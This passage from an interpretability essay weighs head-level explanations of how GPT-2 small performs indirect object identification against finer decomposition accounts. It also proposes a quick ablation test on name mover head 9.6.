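The list of heads is still the better starting point for explaining how GPT-2 small does IOI. A person can remember its three steps and use them to predict what the model will do. The steps correctly predicted that repeating the right name would cause more mistakes, and the same 26 heads turned up again on the altered prompts. Interventions that change the model's answer also support most of the heads on the list.

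The finer account falls far short of that standard. Cao and colleagues name about 45 pieces for six heads, while roughly 2,300 pieces are active at a typical token across the 72 matrices. Those 45 are readable partly because somebody selected them for an explanation that was already known. VPD's graphs for the princess prompt have a similar problem, since only the fragile six-piece version is easy to follow.

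Short descriptions can be clear but wrong. The label "previous-token head" leaves out head 4.11's preference for names. In Bushnaq and colleagues' model, one mechanism is spread across several heads, so a list of heads would have split it up. Model editing is a more practical reason to look inside heads. Ablating all of head 8.6 removes everything it does on every kind of text, when the aim may be to change only how it treats repeated names. The pieces that decomposition currently finds allow such an edit only with side effects, while ablating whole heads doesn't allow it at all.

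The name movers are a good case for comparing the two kinds of account, because the accounts lead to different predictions about them. If head 9.6 works largely through gender, deleting 740V should hurt performance more on prompts with "Mary" and "John" than on prompts with "Mary" and "Alice". If the head copies whichever name it attends to, the deletion should hurt performance about equally on both. Testing both kinds of prompt would take a few minutes and show whether the finer labels help predict anything that the label "name mover" does not.
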